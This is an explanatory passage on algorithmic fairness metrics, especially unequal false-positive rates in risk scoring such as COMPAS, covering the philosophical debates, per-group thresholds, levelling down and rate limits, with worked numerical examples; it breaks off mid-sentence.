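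For scores, the identity requires calibration across the whole population, which may fail when a developer uses the model on new people. This isn't a concern for a classifier, because the first step calibrates its flags by construction. The identity covers two groups, and its simple link with accuracy holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. When the outcome is a quantity, such as income, a more accurate model can have a larger total.

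### Flagging the same share of each group

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the flag rate, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, to be the same in every group. The original model fails because it flags 38% of group A and 24% of group B. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) points out that a perfect classifier can also fail, and one would fail here because it would flag 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

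Demographic parity can hold while the false-positive rates differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and an operator knows exactly who has the trait but must flag 30% of each group. In group A, 400 people have the trait, and the operator flags 300 of them and nobody else, for an FPR of 0%. In group B, only 200 people have the trait, so the operator flags all of them and another 100 people solely to reach 30%, for an FPR of 12.5%.

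Adding predictive parity doesn't close the gap in false-positive rates. If the system flags 30% of each group and 60% of the flags are correct, it wrongly flags 120 people in each group. That is 20% of the people without the trait in group A but 15% in group B, where more people lack the trait. Garg and colleagues show that the true-positive rates must also differ if the flag rate and the PPV are equal across groups but the base rates are not. The share of a group that the system correctly flags equals the flag rate times the PPV, and it also equals the base rate times the TPR. Group B has half the base rate of group A, so its TPR must be twice as high, at 90% compared with 45%.

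Predictive equality can hold together with any one of the other criteria. In this table, the FPR is 10% in both groups, and group B's figures stay the same throughout.

| Criterion met besides predictive equality | TPR in A | TPR in B | PPV in A | PPV in B | Flag rate in A | Flag rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 80% | 80% | 84% | 67% | 38% | 24% |
| Predictive parity | 30% | 80% | 67% | 67% | 18% | 24% |
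| Demographic parity | 45% | 80% | 75% | 67% | 24% | 24% |

Whether equal flag rates are desirable depends on the use. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for hiring and admissions, where an organisation may want or need to choose people from each group in equal proportion. She finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending and leaves it out of her analysis. Demographic parity would require a court to treat equal shares of two groups as high-risk even if one group reoffended twice as often.

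### Whether a longer checklist would certify a model

Each criterion misses something, and Matsui Smola and Smola prove that testing for many at once still cannot certify that a model is fair. They call the result the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

The theorem treats a criterion as a comparison of averages. The auditor chooses a function of the recorded facts about a person, computes its average in each group, and passes the model if the averages are equal. For demographic parity, the function is 1 if the model flags the person and 0 if it does not. Predictive equality uses the same function but averages it only over people who lack the trait.

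If the two groups' data differ in some way, a model that passes every test on a finite list will always fail some other test. For example, suppose everyone in group A has two previous arrests, while half of group B has none and half has four. A test that compared the average number of arrests would find no difference, but a test that compared the share of people with no arrests would. The auditor could add the second test, but two other groups could pass both tests and still differ.

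The proof that such groups always exist starts with two identical groups, divides the possible records into m + 2 types, and changes how common each type is in one group. The m tests impose m conditions on these changes, and the shares must still add up to 100%, which is one more condition. Because there are m + 2 quantities to adjust and only m + 1 conditions, some change always satisfies all of them.

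This argument requires data that can take infinitely many values, or at least more values than the tests can constrain. When an auditor judges a yes-or-no classifier only by the true outcome and the flag, each group's confusion matrix has only four cells. If the two groups have equal base rates, TPRs and FPRs, each cell has the same share in both groups, and any rate calculated from the cells is also equal. The theorem applies to the more detailed data that the cells summarize, such as the full range of scores or the personal facts that produced them.

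A longer list of tests reduces what can remain hidden, but not every remaining difference is a matter of fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that a failed test shows only that the groups' data differ, and that whether this matters depends on the decision. In their experiments, they chose the tests mathematically to capture as much variation in the data as possible. Two tests accounted for about 90% of the squared difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, while it took 12 to account for the same share between men and women in the Adult data.

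The theorem concerns differences between groups and sets no standard of accuracy. If two groups had identical data, every average would be the same for both, however bad the model was. If both groups had a base rate of 30%, for example, a coin flip would satisfy equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity. Adding more comparisons between the groups would not exclude it. The auditor would need to set a standard for each group, such as a minimum true-positive rate and a maximum false-positive rate.

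## What else moves a group's false-positive rate

A group's false-positive rate (FPR) can change even when the system's decision about each person stays the same. The rate depends on who belongs to the group and how their risks are spread. The measured rate also depends on whether the records correctly show who has the trait. A gap between two groups can therefore have several causes, and philosophers disagree about whether the gap is unfair in itself.

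### Who belongs to the group

In the worked example, the model wrongly flags 60 of the 600 people in group A who lack the trait, a rate of 10%. Suppose 400 more people without the trait join the group, and the model flags none of them. The rate falls to 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. Group B's rate is still 10%, so the Predictive Equality difference grows from zero to 4 percentage points, even though the model treats everyone who was already in group A exactly as before.

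Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give an example from criminal justice. Suppose prosecutors start enforcing low-level drug laws, mostly against Black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violent crime, so courts release them before trial. The policy arguably harms Black communities, yet it lowers the FPR for Black defendants because it adds people only to the denominator. If prosecutors dropped the policy, the rate would rise again.

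A comparison of false-positive rates also leaves out how people came to be assessed. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) warn in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a model can meet a fairness criterion among the people it assesses even if those people were selected unfairly, for instance because police targeted racial minorities for arrest.

### How risk is spread within the group

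Two groups with the same average risk and the same threshold can still have different false-positive rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and a base rate of 30%, and the scores are accurate probabilities.

| | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 500 people at 20%, 500 at 40% | 750 people at 10%, 250 at 90% |
| FPR with a threshold of 50% | 0% (0 of 700) | 3.6% (25 of 700) |
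| FPR with a threshold of 25% | 43% (300 of 700) | 3.6% (25 of 700) |

The groups' false-positive rates can differ even when both are held to the same standard. At the higher threshold, only the group with the wide spread has any false positives, but at the lower threshold the other group's false-positive rate is 39 percentage points higher.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues made the same point with simulated data. They drew risk scores for two imaginary populations from beta distributions, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1, with the same average. The population with more people at very high scores had both a higher detention rate and a higher FPR under a single threshold.

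Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The marginal person is the one whose risk is just high enough for a flag, and two groups face the same standard if that person is equally risky in both. The FPR also depends on people far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. The problem first arose in studies of human decisions, where researchers could not see the threshold and tried to infer it from the results. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, an auditor can inspect an algorithm's threshold directly.

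Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model of violent reoffending on the Broward County records and chose the single threshold that would detain 30% of defendants. Among defendants who committed no violent crime, this rule would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Different base rates contribute to this gap, since police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a violent offence. A higher FPR can therefore mean that a group faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or that it has a higher base rate.

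A group can have a higher false-positive rate even when the model's information about it is no worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel checked this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%. In their Broward model, the AUC was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so the predictions were slightly better for Black defendants, who had the higher false-positive rate.

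They then made the scores for Black defendants less informative by merging low-risk and high-risk people into larger and larger groups and giving everyone in a group its average score. With the threshold fixed at 25%, this moved people below it and reduced the FPR for Black defendants. The rate matched that of white defendants only when the AUC had fallen to 57%. By then, chance rather than risk determined which Black defendants the rule still detained.

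### When the records are wrong

The FPR covers people who lack the trait, but an auditor can only count people recorded as lacking it. In criminal justice, those records are usually of arrests rather than crimes.

Suppose the trait in the worked example is reoffending, and police arrest every reoffender in group B but only half of those in group A, whether or not the model flagged them. The other 200 reoffenders in group A appear in the records as people who did not reoffend.

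| Group A | In truth | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 60 | 220 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 540 | 580 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 27.5% |

Group B's true and recorded false-positive rates are both 10%. The true Predictive Equality difference is zero, but the auditor measures 17.5 points.

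The same error can hide a gap. If the model wrongly flagged 220 of the 800 people in group B who did not reoffend, group B's true rate would be 27.5%, compared with 10% in group A. But the records would show 27.5% for both groups, so the auditor would measure no difference.

Missed offences raise the measured FPR of any system that does better than chance, because the data then count some reoffenders, whom the system flags more often, as non-reoffenders. If police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, this error would tend to inflate the white rate more, so the true gap for COMPAS could be larger than the 21 points that ProPublica measured.

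Wrongful arrests can lower the measured false-positive rate. If police wrongly arrested 30 of the 60 people in group A who were flagged but had not reoffended, and no other non-reoffenders, the records would count those 30 flags as correct. The measured rate would fall from 10% (60 of 600) to 5.3% (30 of 570).

Biased arrest data can also affect the scores themselves. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially minor drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk for minorities. Developers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias.

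The same concern arose in a 1976 case described in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020), in which Oklahoma used drunk-driving arrests to justify a higher drinking age for men. Justice Brennan of the US Supreme Court doubted the figures because police might arrest a reckless young man but escort a young woman home.

### When nobody observes the outcome

Sometimes the outcome is missing. A defendant in jail can't be rearrested, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem selective labels.

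Suppose courts detain a random half of the people the model flags in group A, and nobody in group B. Among the people released, the measured FPR is 5.3% in group A (30 of 570) and 10% in group B, so the model appears to wrongly flag people less often in the group that courts detain more often.

An analyst could fill the gap by assuming that everyone in detention would have reoffended. In this example that gives 5.3% again, because the assumption turns 30 wrong flags into correct ones. Mitchell and colleagues consider such assumptions convenient but unlikely to hold.

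A fraud agency that investigates only the claimants it flags learns how many flags were wrong, so it can calculate the positive predictive value (PPV). It can't calculate the false-positive rate (FPR), because it doesn't know how many of the claimants it didn't flag were honest. It could estimate the FPR by also investigating a random sample of those claimants.

### Long's argument that a higher rate grounds no complaint

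Even if the records contain no errors, the gap may not be unfair. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false-positive rates are not a form of procedural unfairness.

In Long's main example, a teacher marks essays from two sections of a course. Each essay deserves an A or a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
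| Essays that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Essays that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to essays that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False-positive rate | 10% (2 of 20) | 40% (4 of 10) |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserves an A and gets a B. He complains that the marking is unfair to his section, because students there who deserve an A are four times as likely to get a B. Long accepts that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not that he can complain on behalf of section 2. The argument has three premises:

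1. A higher FPR gives the members of a group no reason to prefer to have belonged to a group with a lower one.
2. If an inequality gives them no such reason, it does not give them a complaint of procedural unfairness.
3. If no member has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

So unequal false-positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair. Long strengthens the first premise by changing the numbers. Suppose the teacher marks section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, of which only 75% are correct. The FPR in section 1 is now 15%, still well below 40%, but Filbert should prefer section 2 because the marking there is more lenient.

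The first premise is the questionable one. A student who knew only that an essay deserved an A might well prefer section 1. Long answers that the teacher marks both sections by the same standard, so changing sections would not make Filbert's essay look any better. On this view, section 2 has a higher rate because more of its A essays look like B essays.

That answer is weaker when belonging to a group changes the evidence. A Black defendant who will not reoffend may have a longer arrest record because police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. This defendant has a reason to wish they had belonged to another group, since their record would then be shorter and their score lower. Long could reply that the complaint is about policing, not the FPR. Long also accepts that COMPAS scores probably misstate the risk of crime, because they predict rearrest. But the defendant's complaint would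 still be sound, and the heavier policing behind it may also contribute to the FPR gap.

Long also considers the intuition that people who lack the trait should all face the same risk of a wrong flag. Suppose a caving trip must exclude 30 of 150 people, and the organisers know that all 150 are short enough to go. A fair lottery would give each person, man or woman, a 20% chance of exclusion. Long argues that the intuition comes from cases like this, where the decision maker knows the truth. A judge does not know who will reoffend and can only respond to each defendant's risk.

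Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, by contrast, hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. Whether this principle supports predictive equality depends on which feature justifies detention. It does if that feature is whether the person will actually reoffend. If the feature is instead the risk that a judge can estimate from the evidence, the principle supports a single risk threshold.

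Long's second argument is that equal false-positive rates would require implausible changes. The teacher would have to mark section 2 more leniently or section 1 more harshly, which seems unfair. If a programme gave money to people at high risk of rearrest, equalising the rates would also mean raising the threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. The second case is less persuasive because a flag there is a benefit, and someone could support predictive equality only where a flag does harm.

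A group with a higher base rate can have a lower FPR, even when the score is calibrated and the threshold is uniform. Long also overstates how closely the two rates are linked, claiming that the FPR will always be higher in the group with the higher base rate under these conditions. Suppose half of one group has a risk of 95% and the other half 5%, while half of a second group has a risk of 60% and the other half 20%. With a threshold of 50%, the FPR is 5% in the first group and 33% in the second, although the first has the higher base rate (50% compared with 40%).

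### Hellman's case for the balance of errors

Hellman, a legal scholar, gives error rates more moral weight. A reliable score helps a judge decide what to believe, but fairness usually concerns what the judge does, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, while airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist.

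Suppose juries could convict Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, but needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants. That would plainly be racial discrimination. Hellman argues that striking a different balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals for each race would also be discrimination, because this is another way of describing the same rule.

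Hellman compares groups by the ratio of their false-positive rate to their false-negative rate, and calls equal ratios "error ratio parity". In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). COMPAS seems to have given less weight to avoiding a wrong flag when the defendant was Black.

Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading, because the ratio depends on who is in the group. It would be very different if police arrested the first 100 people they met. Unequal ratios are therefore not unfair in themselves, but Hellman argues that they matter for two reasons.

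The first is that they show how much harm inaccurate data could do, which justifies spending more to check it. The second is that even accurate data may reflect an earlier wrong. If people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them uses one injustice to justify another. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice" and thinks groups with a history of mistreatment are especially at risk of it.

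Error ratio parity can also miss large differences in error rates between groups. If a system's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 5% in one group and both 40% in another, the ratio is 1 in each group, even though the system makes eight times as many errors per person in the second. The Predictive Equality difference would be 35 points.

Hellman and Long are closer in practice than their conclusions suggest. Both deny that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, and both accept them as a reason to examine the system. They disagree about how much attention the rates deserve. Long calls equal false-positive rates "a distraction, not a guide", while Hellman thinks a large disparity creates a moral duty to investigate.

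### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the criteria on a clearly fair prediction. Each person gets a random coin and goes to a randomly chosen room, A or B. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
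| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False-positive rate | 30% (3 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| False-negative rate | 10% (1 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Ratio of the two rates | 3 | 1 |

*The figures assume that each set of coins lands heads exactly as often as its labels predict.*

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, but the false-positive rates differ by 10 points. The ratios differ too, so the algorithm also fails Hellman's measure, although Hellman never claimed that a fair system must satisfy it. Base rates are 50% in both rooms, so they cannot be the cause of these differences. The algorithm satisfies only one of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

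*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a direct reply that Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, describes their objection that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a person's risk score is based on what other people did. In their view, the fairness criteria should apply only to the second kind of prediction.

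Fleisher answers with a modified example in which each coin comes from a factory run of coins that all have the same bias, and the algorithm labels it by how other coins from that run have landed. The algorithm still seems fair, even though it judges each coin by others. This is enough to support Hedden's logical point, because a single fair system with unequal rates shows that fairness does not require equal rates.

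The example is less helpful for judging a real gap because Hedden's rooms hold only 20 people each. If thousands of people went to each room at random, the two rooms would have nearly the same mix of coins, and the gap would almost disappear. A large gap between two large groups therefore suggests that membership is connected with the evidence or the outcome. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, affects the features on which predictions depend, and that violating a criterion may be some evidence of unfairness.

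### What a gap is evidence of

Fleisher argues that all such fairness criteria should serve as evidence, and that the strength of the evidence depends on what people know about the system and its setting. This is the most defensible way to read a gap in false-positive rates. A gap is informative because biased records, unequal thresholds and careless modelling can produce it, but it does not prove unfairness, because accurate scores and a single threshold can produce it too.

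Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a scheme that shows why the evidence is useful. A decision maker wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the threshold for detention is a 30% risk. The decision maker uses criminal records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%.

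The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the rule detains no white defendants. If a fifth of Black defendants are in the high-risk class, it detains 15% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend. An auditor who checked only calibration and thresholds would find nothing wrong, but the 15-point gap in false-positive rates would give them a reason to ask how the developer calculated the scores.

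A single threshold is not a neutral standard of fairness either. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision maker's interests, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. Mitchell and colleagues add that the case for a single threshold assumes that an error does the same harm whoever it affects, and that total harm is the sum of the individual harms. Long accepts that harms may not add up this way. If each needless detention hurts a community more when many of its members are already in jail, a high FPR makes further false positives more harmful and can justify a higher threshold for that group.

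A gap of zero may need explaining too, because accurate scores and a single threshold will rarely produce exactly equal rates when groups have different distributions of risk. In the calibrated example of the previous section, the FPR was 12% in group A and 4% in group B. A developer could close that gap by flagging 67 of group B's low scorers at random, which would raise its rate to 12%. This would hold group B to a harsher standard, because each of those 67 people has a 4% risk, the same as 550 people in group A whom the system does not flag.

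Equal false-positive rates also don't resolve non-comparative complaints, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers. These complaints concern how a system treats someone, regardless of how it treats others. An honest claimant flagged by a fraud detector has such a complaint even if the false-positive rate is the same in every district.

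## Adjusting a system to equalise or limit false-positive rates

A developer who finds a gap in false-positive rates (FPRs) can often close it without retraining the model. The usual method is to leave the risk scores unchanged and set a separate decision threshold for each group. Raising a group's threshold lowers its FPR, so the developer can adjust the thresholds until the rates match.

### A separate threshold for each group

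Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 40% and 20%, and a calibrated model gives them these risk scores:

| Group | Score | People | Have the trait | Lack the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 240 | 216 | 24 |
| A | 80% | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| A | 60% | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| A | 9% | 580 | 52 | 528 |
| B | 80% | 160 | 128 | 32 |
| B | 33% | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| B | 20% | 40 | 8 | 32 |
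| B | 6% | 752 | 48 | 704 |

With a single threshold of 50%, the FPR is 12% in group A (72 of 600) and 4% in group B (32 of 800). The developer can equalise the rates by raising A's threshold, lowering B's, or doing both.

| Rule | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | FPR in A | FPR in B | TPR in A | TPR in B | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 50% | 50% | 12% | 4% | 87% | 64% | 228 |
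| Raise A's | 85% | 50% | 4% | 4% | 54% | 64% | 312 |
| Lower B's | 50% | 15% | 12% | 12% | 87% | 76% | 268 |
| Move both | 70% | 30% | 8% | 8% | 78% | 72% | 256 |

The last three rules all have a Predictive Equality difference of zero but affect people differently. Raising A's threshold spares 48 people in group A a wrong flag and misses 132 more who have the trait. Lowering B's threshold wrongly flags 64 more people in group B and spares nobody in group A. Moving both thresholds makes the fewest errors of any rule with equal false-positive rates, but it means flagging people in group B with a 33% risk while not flagging people in group A with a 60% risk.

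*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 50%, the FPR is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% raises its FPR to 26.9%, which closes the gap. The system then misses 27% of the positive cases in that group instead of 53%, but the share of its flags that are correct (the positive predictive value) falls from 68.5% to about 54%. In a fraud detector, this change would make honest claimants in the second group almost three times as likely to be flagged, without helping honest claimants in the first group.

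### Why thresholds are the best rule under the constraint

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if false-positive rates must be equal across groups, the rule with the highest immediate utility (crimes prevented minus the cost of detention) sets a separate risk threshold for each group. Without that constraint, the best rule uses one threshold for everyone, set at the risk where the benefit of detaining someone equals the cost.

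The proof shows how to improve any other rule. If a rule does not follow a threshold within some group, it must detain some people in that group while releasing others who are riskier. Suppose it detains 40 people with a 10% risk and releases 90 people with a 60% risk. Now reverse those decisions:

- Releasing the 40 frees 36 people who would commit no violent crime and 4 who would.
- Detaining the 90 adds 36 people who would commit no violent crime and 54 who would.

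The number of needless detentions stays the same, so the FPR does too, but the rule now detains 50 more people who would have committed a violent crime. A swap like this is possible whenever a rule departs from a threshold. Low-risk people are more likely to be harmless, so releasing a few of them lets the rule detain a larger number of high-risk people at the same FPR.

The argument also works if the law or a policy allows the groups' rates to differ by a fixed amount, since the swap changes neither group's rate. The argument assumes that the scores are true probabilities and vary continuously. With a coarse score, such as the ten COMPAS levels, there may be no pair of thresholds that gives exactly equal rates. The operator would then have to flag a random share of the people at one level.

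### Randomised thresholds for equalised odds

Equalised odds also requires equal true-positive rates (TPRs), and a fixed threshold for each group often can't match both rates. As a group's threshold moves, its FPR and TPR trace a curve on the plot described earlier. Hardt and colleagues point out that fixed thresholds can satisfy equalised odds only where the groups' curves meet. The curves may meet only at the corners, where the system flags everyone or no one.

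A developer can equalise both the false-positive rate (FPR) and the true-positive rate (TPR) by choosing the threshold partly at random. Suppose that at an FPR of 10%, a score has a TPR of 80% in group A but only 60% in group B. For each person in group A, the developer can choose with equal probability between a strict threshold, with an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 35%, and a lenient one, with an FPR of 18% and a TPR of 85%. Group A's average rates are then 10% and 60%, the same as group B's. The system flags everyone in group A above the strict threshold, no one below the lenient one, and each person in between with a probability of 50%.

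At any given FPR, a system adjusted in this way can do no better than it does for the group with the worst predictions. In the example, it misses 40% of the cases in group A, twice as many as before, and two people in that group with the same score can get different decisions by chance. A system can satisfy predictive equality without random decisions if its scores are fine-grained enough.

Hardt and colleagues also cover the case where the developer has only the flags, not the scores. For each group, the developer sets the probability of keeping a flag and the probability of adding one to an unflagged person. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, finds the best values for these four probabilities.

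### The Broward County experiment

To estimate the practical downsides of equalising false-positive rates, Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own model of violent reoffending from ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants. The model used every available feature except race to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Its AUC was 0.75, slightly better than the COMPAS violence score's 0.73, and adding race did not improve it.

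They then searched for the thresholds that would detain 30% of defendants and prevent as much violent crime as possible, with and without a fairness requirement. The 30% matches the share of defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data. Each time, they used 70% of the records to train the model and set the thresholds, and the rest to measure the results.

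This table shows the average adverse effect of each requirement compared with a single threshold. The single threshold gave false-positive rates of 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants. "Low risk" means that the person would have been released under the single threshold.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
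|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Out of 1,000 defendants, the court would detain 300 under any of these rules. With equal false-positive rates, about 42 of the 300 would be low-risk people detained in place of 42 riskier ones. The 7% is a relative increase, so for every 100 violent crimes that released defendants would commit under the single threshold, there would be about 107 with equal false-positive rates.

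Because the experiment fixed the number of detentions, lowering the false-positive rate for Black defendants required raising it for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not report the equalised rate, so the size of that increase is unknown. A court could instead detain fewer people by raising the threshold only for Black defendants. That would mean fewer needless detentions and more crime than in their estimate.

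The 7% estimate relies on arrest data, so it counts a violent crime only if police made an arrest. If biased arrests lead the model to understate the risk of white defendants, equalising false-positive rates would increase violent crime by less than 7%, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crime is in line with victims' reports. The estimate also treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, although jailing a child's only carer does more harm than most detentions. It ignores long-term effects, such as how detention affects a person's later chances.

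The trade-off may be smaller elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 2021 research which found that, in criminal justice, education and housing programmes, it was usually small when developers adjusted a model's outputs after training.

Separate thresholds for each race would also face a legal obstacle in the United States, where courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest alternatives that keep a single threshold. A court could raise the threshold for everyone, collect better data to reduce errors, or replace jail with community supervision so that a wrong flag does less harm.

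### Why equal rates often mean levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" to mean harming a better-served group without helping anyone else. They argue that this normally results from maximising accuracy while requiring equality, because changing a model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these.

In the example at the start of this section, removing the flags from the 60 people in group A with a score of 60% corrects 24 wrong flags but misses 36 more cases, a net increase of 12 errors. This lowers A's FPR from 12% to 8%. Lowering it to 4% would also mean removing the flags from the people with a score of 80%, which would add another 72 errors. Raising B's FPR from 4% to 8% instead, by flagging the 48 people with a score of 33%, adds only 16. A developer who wants equal rates and the fewest errors will therefore move both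 thresholds.

But changing group B's threshold does not help group A. If the developer raised A's threshold to 70% and left B's at 50%, the false-positive rates would be 8% for A and 4% for B. The system would make 240 wrong decisions instead of 256, and it would wrongly flag 32 fewer people in group B. The only drawbacks would be that the rates are unequal and that the system would find 16 fewer people in group B who have the trait. Missing those people could matter in medicine, but predictive equality does not measure missed cases.

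Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real software by running the example code from Fairlearn's quick-start guide on the Adult census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They made the decision trees deeper, so that the model could treat men and women differently, and enforced three criteria one at a time. One was equality of the true-negative rate, which amounts to predictive equality. Women had the higher rate to begin with, and enforcing equality raised the rate for men and lowered it for women. The other two criteria, equal opportunity and demographic parity, also improved results for one group and worsened them for the other, as did a method from AIF360.

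Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone do not prove that the losses were avoidable. But with separate thresholds the losses are avoidable, because one group's threshold does not affect the other group's rate.

The outcome can be worse when a model cannot distinguish the groups, or when developers do not check its error rates on new data. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review by Zietlow and others in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap in true-positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

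### When levelling down can be justified

Someone who values equality for its own sake can accept levelling down, and some laws may require it. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that, for everyone else, levelling down must serve a further purpose, and they describe two.

There can be two reasons to make things worse for the better-off group. One is to remove an entrenched advantage in how something scarce is shared. If a university spends far more on men's sport than on women's and cannot afford to match it, cutting the men's budget can be fair because it frees money for the women. The other is protest. In 2004 Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had ruled on same-sex marriage, to put pressure on the state. A developer could similarly make a model worse for the group it serves best, so that a client cannot use it until it works for everyone.

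Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that either purpose often applies to machine learning. A low error rate is not a scarce good, so making a cancer test less accurate for white patients does not make it more accurate for Black patients. Developers also rarely give a reason for levelling down, and many do not know they have done it, because they report only the gap between groups.

The argument from scarcity is stronger when an organisation must flag a fixed number of people. If a tax office has to audit exactly 1,000 people a year, sparing honest taxpayers in one district means auditing more people in another. The extra wrong audits in one district therefore benefit people in the other, and sharing them more evenly may be fair. The Broward County experiment also flagged a fixed number of people, but only because the researchers set the detention rate at 30%, whereas a real court can detain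 fewer people.

### Limits on the rate itself

A developer or regulator can set a ceiling that no group's FPR may exceed, instead of requiring equal rates. In the example, a ceiling of 8% requires a higher threshold for group A, leaves group B's threshold unchanged, and results in 240 wrong decisions.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose limits on false-positive rates (FPRs) under the name "minimum rate constraints". A maximum FPR of 8% is equivalent to a minimum true-negative rate of 92%. These limits do not reward levelling down, because raising one group's FPR does not help a model meet them.

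One study compared the two approaches on the Adult data by adjusting a separate threshold for each sex and plotting the most accurate results. Minimising the difference in true-negative rates tended to lower the better-served group's rate. Maximising the lowest rate instead raised the worse-served group's rate until it nearly matched the other's, and the difference then stayed close to zero. These results come from the training data, because the patterns were less clear on new data.

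A strict enough limit can therefore also produce equality, but usually with lower accuracy. In the example, a ceiling of 4% gives both groups the same false-positive rate but produces 312 wrong decisions, compared with 256 under the most accurate rule with equal rates. Choosing a ceiling means judging how much harm is acceptable, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want people to make that judgement openly for each use.

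A ceiling on the FPR is not enough on its own, because a model that flags no one meets it in every group. *FAIR_XAI* (2026) describes an attempt to make two AI models fairer at detecting depression. At every setting tested, both models classified everyone as not depressed, so they missed every depressed person even though the fairness gap was zero and accuracy was 69.6%.

The remedy is to add a floor on the true-positive rate (TPR). Suppose both groups must have an FPR of at most 8% and a TPR of at least 70%. A system that flags no one now fails, and so does one that flags people at random, because its TPR and FPR are equal and cannot meet both limits. In the example, a threshold of 50% finds only 64% of the cases in group B, so the developer has to lower it to 30%. This doubles group B's FPR to 8%, as the equality rule did, but here the developer accepts the increase in order to find more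 of the people in group B who have the trait.

If the floor were 80%, no thresholds would work, because group A's TPR is only 78% when its FPR is 8%. Either the developer would need better predictions or the regulator would have to relax a limit. Under an equality rule, the developer and regulator never face that choice, because the developer can always comply by making one group's results worse.

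*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas. It would require equal results for each group, but rule out any solution that leaves a group worse off than it would be with no fairness requirement. (The text has "better off" at this point, which must be a slip, since the stated aim is to prevent levelling down.)

### Worst-group and relative-improvement rules

Another approach is to choose the model with the lowest error in whichever group it serves worst. Harming the better-served group does not improve a model's score under this rule. However, some groups are harder to predict than others, whatever the model. If one group's outcomes are mostly chance, its error will always be the highest, and the rule may increase error in other groups for a tiny improvement in that one.

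Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, address this by measuring each group against what is possible for it:

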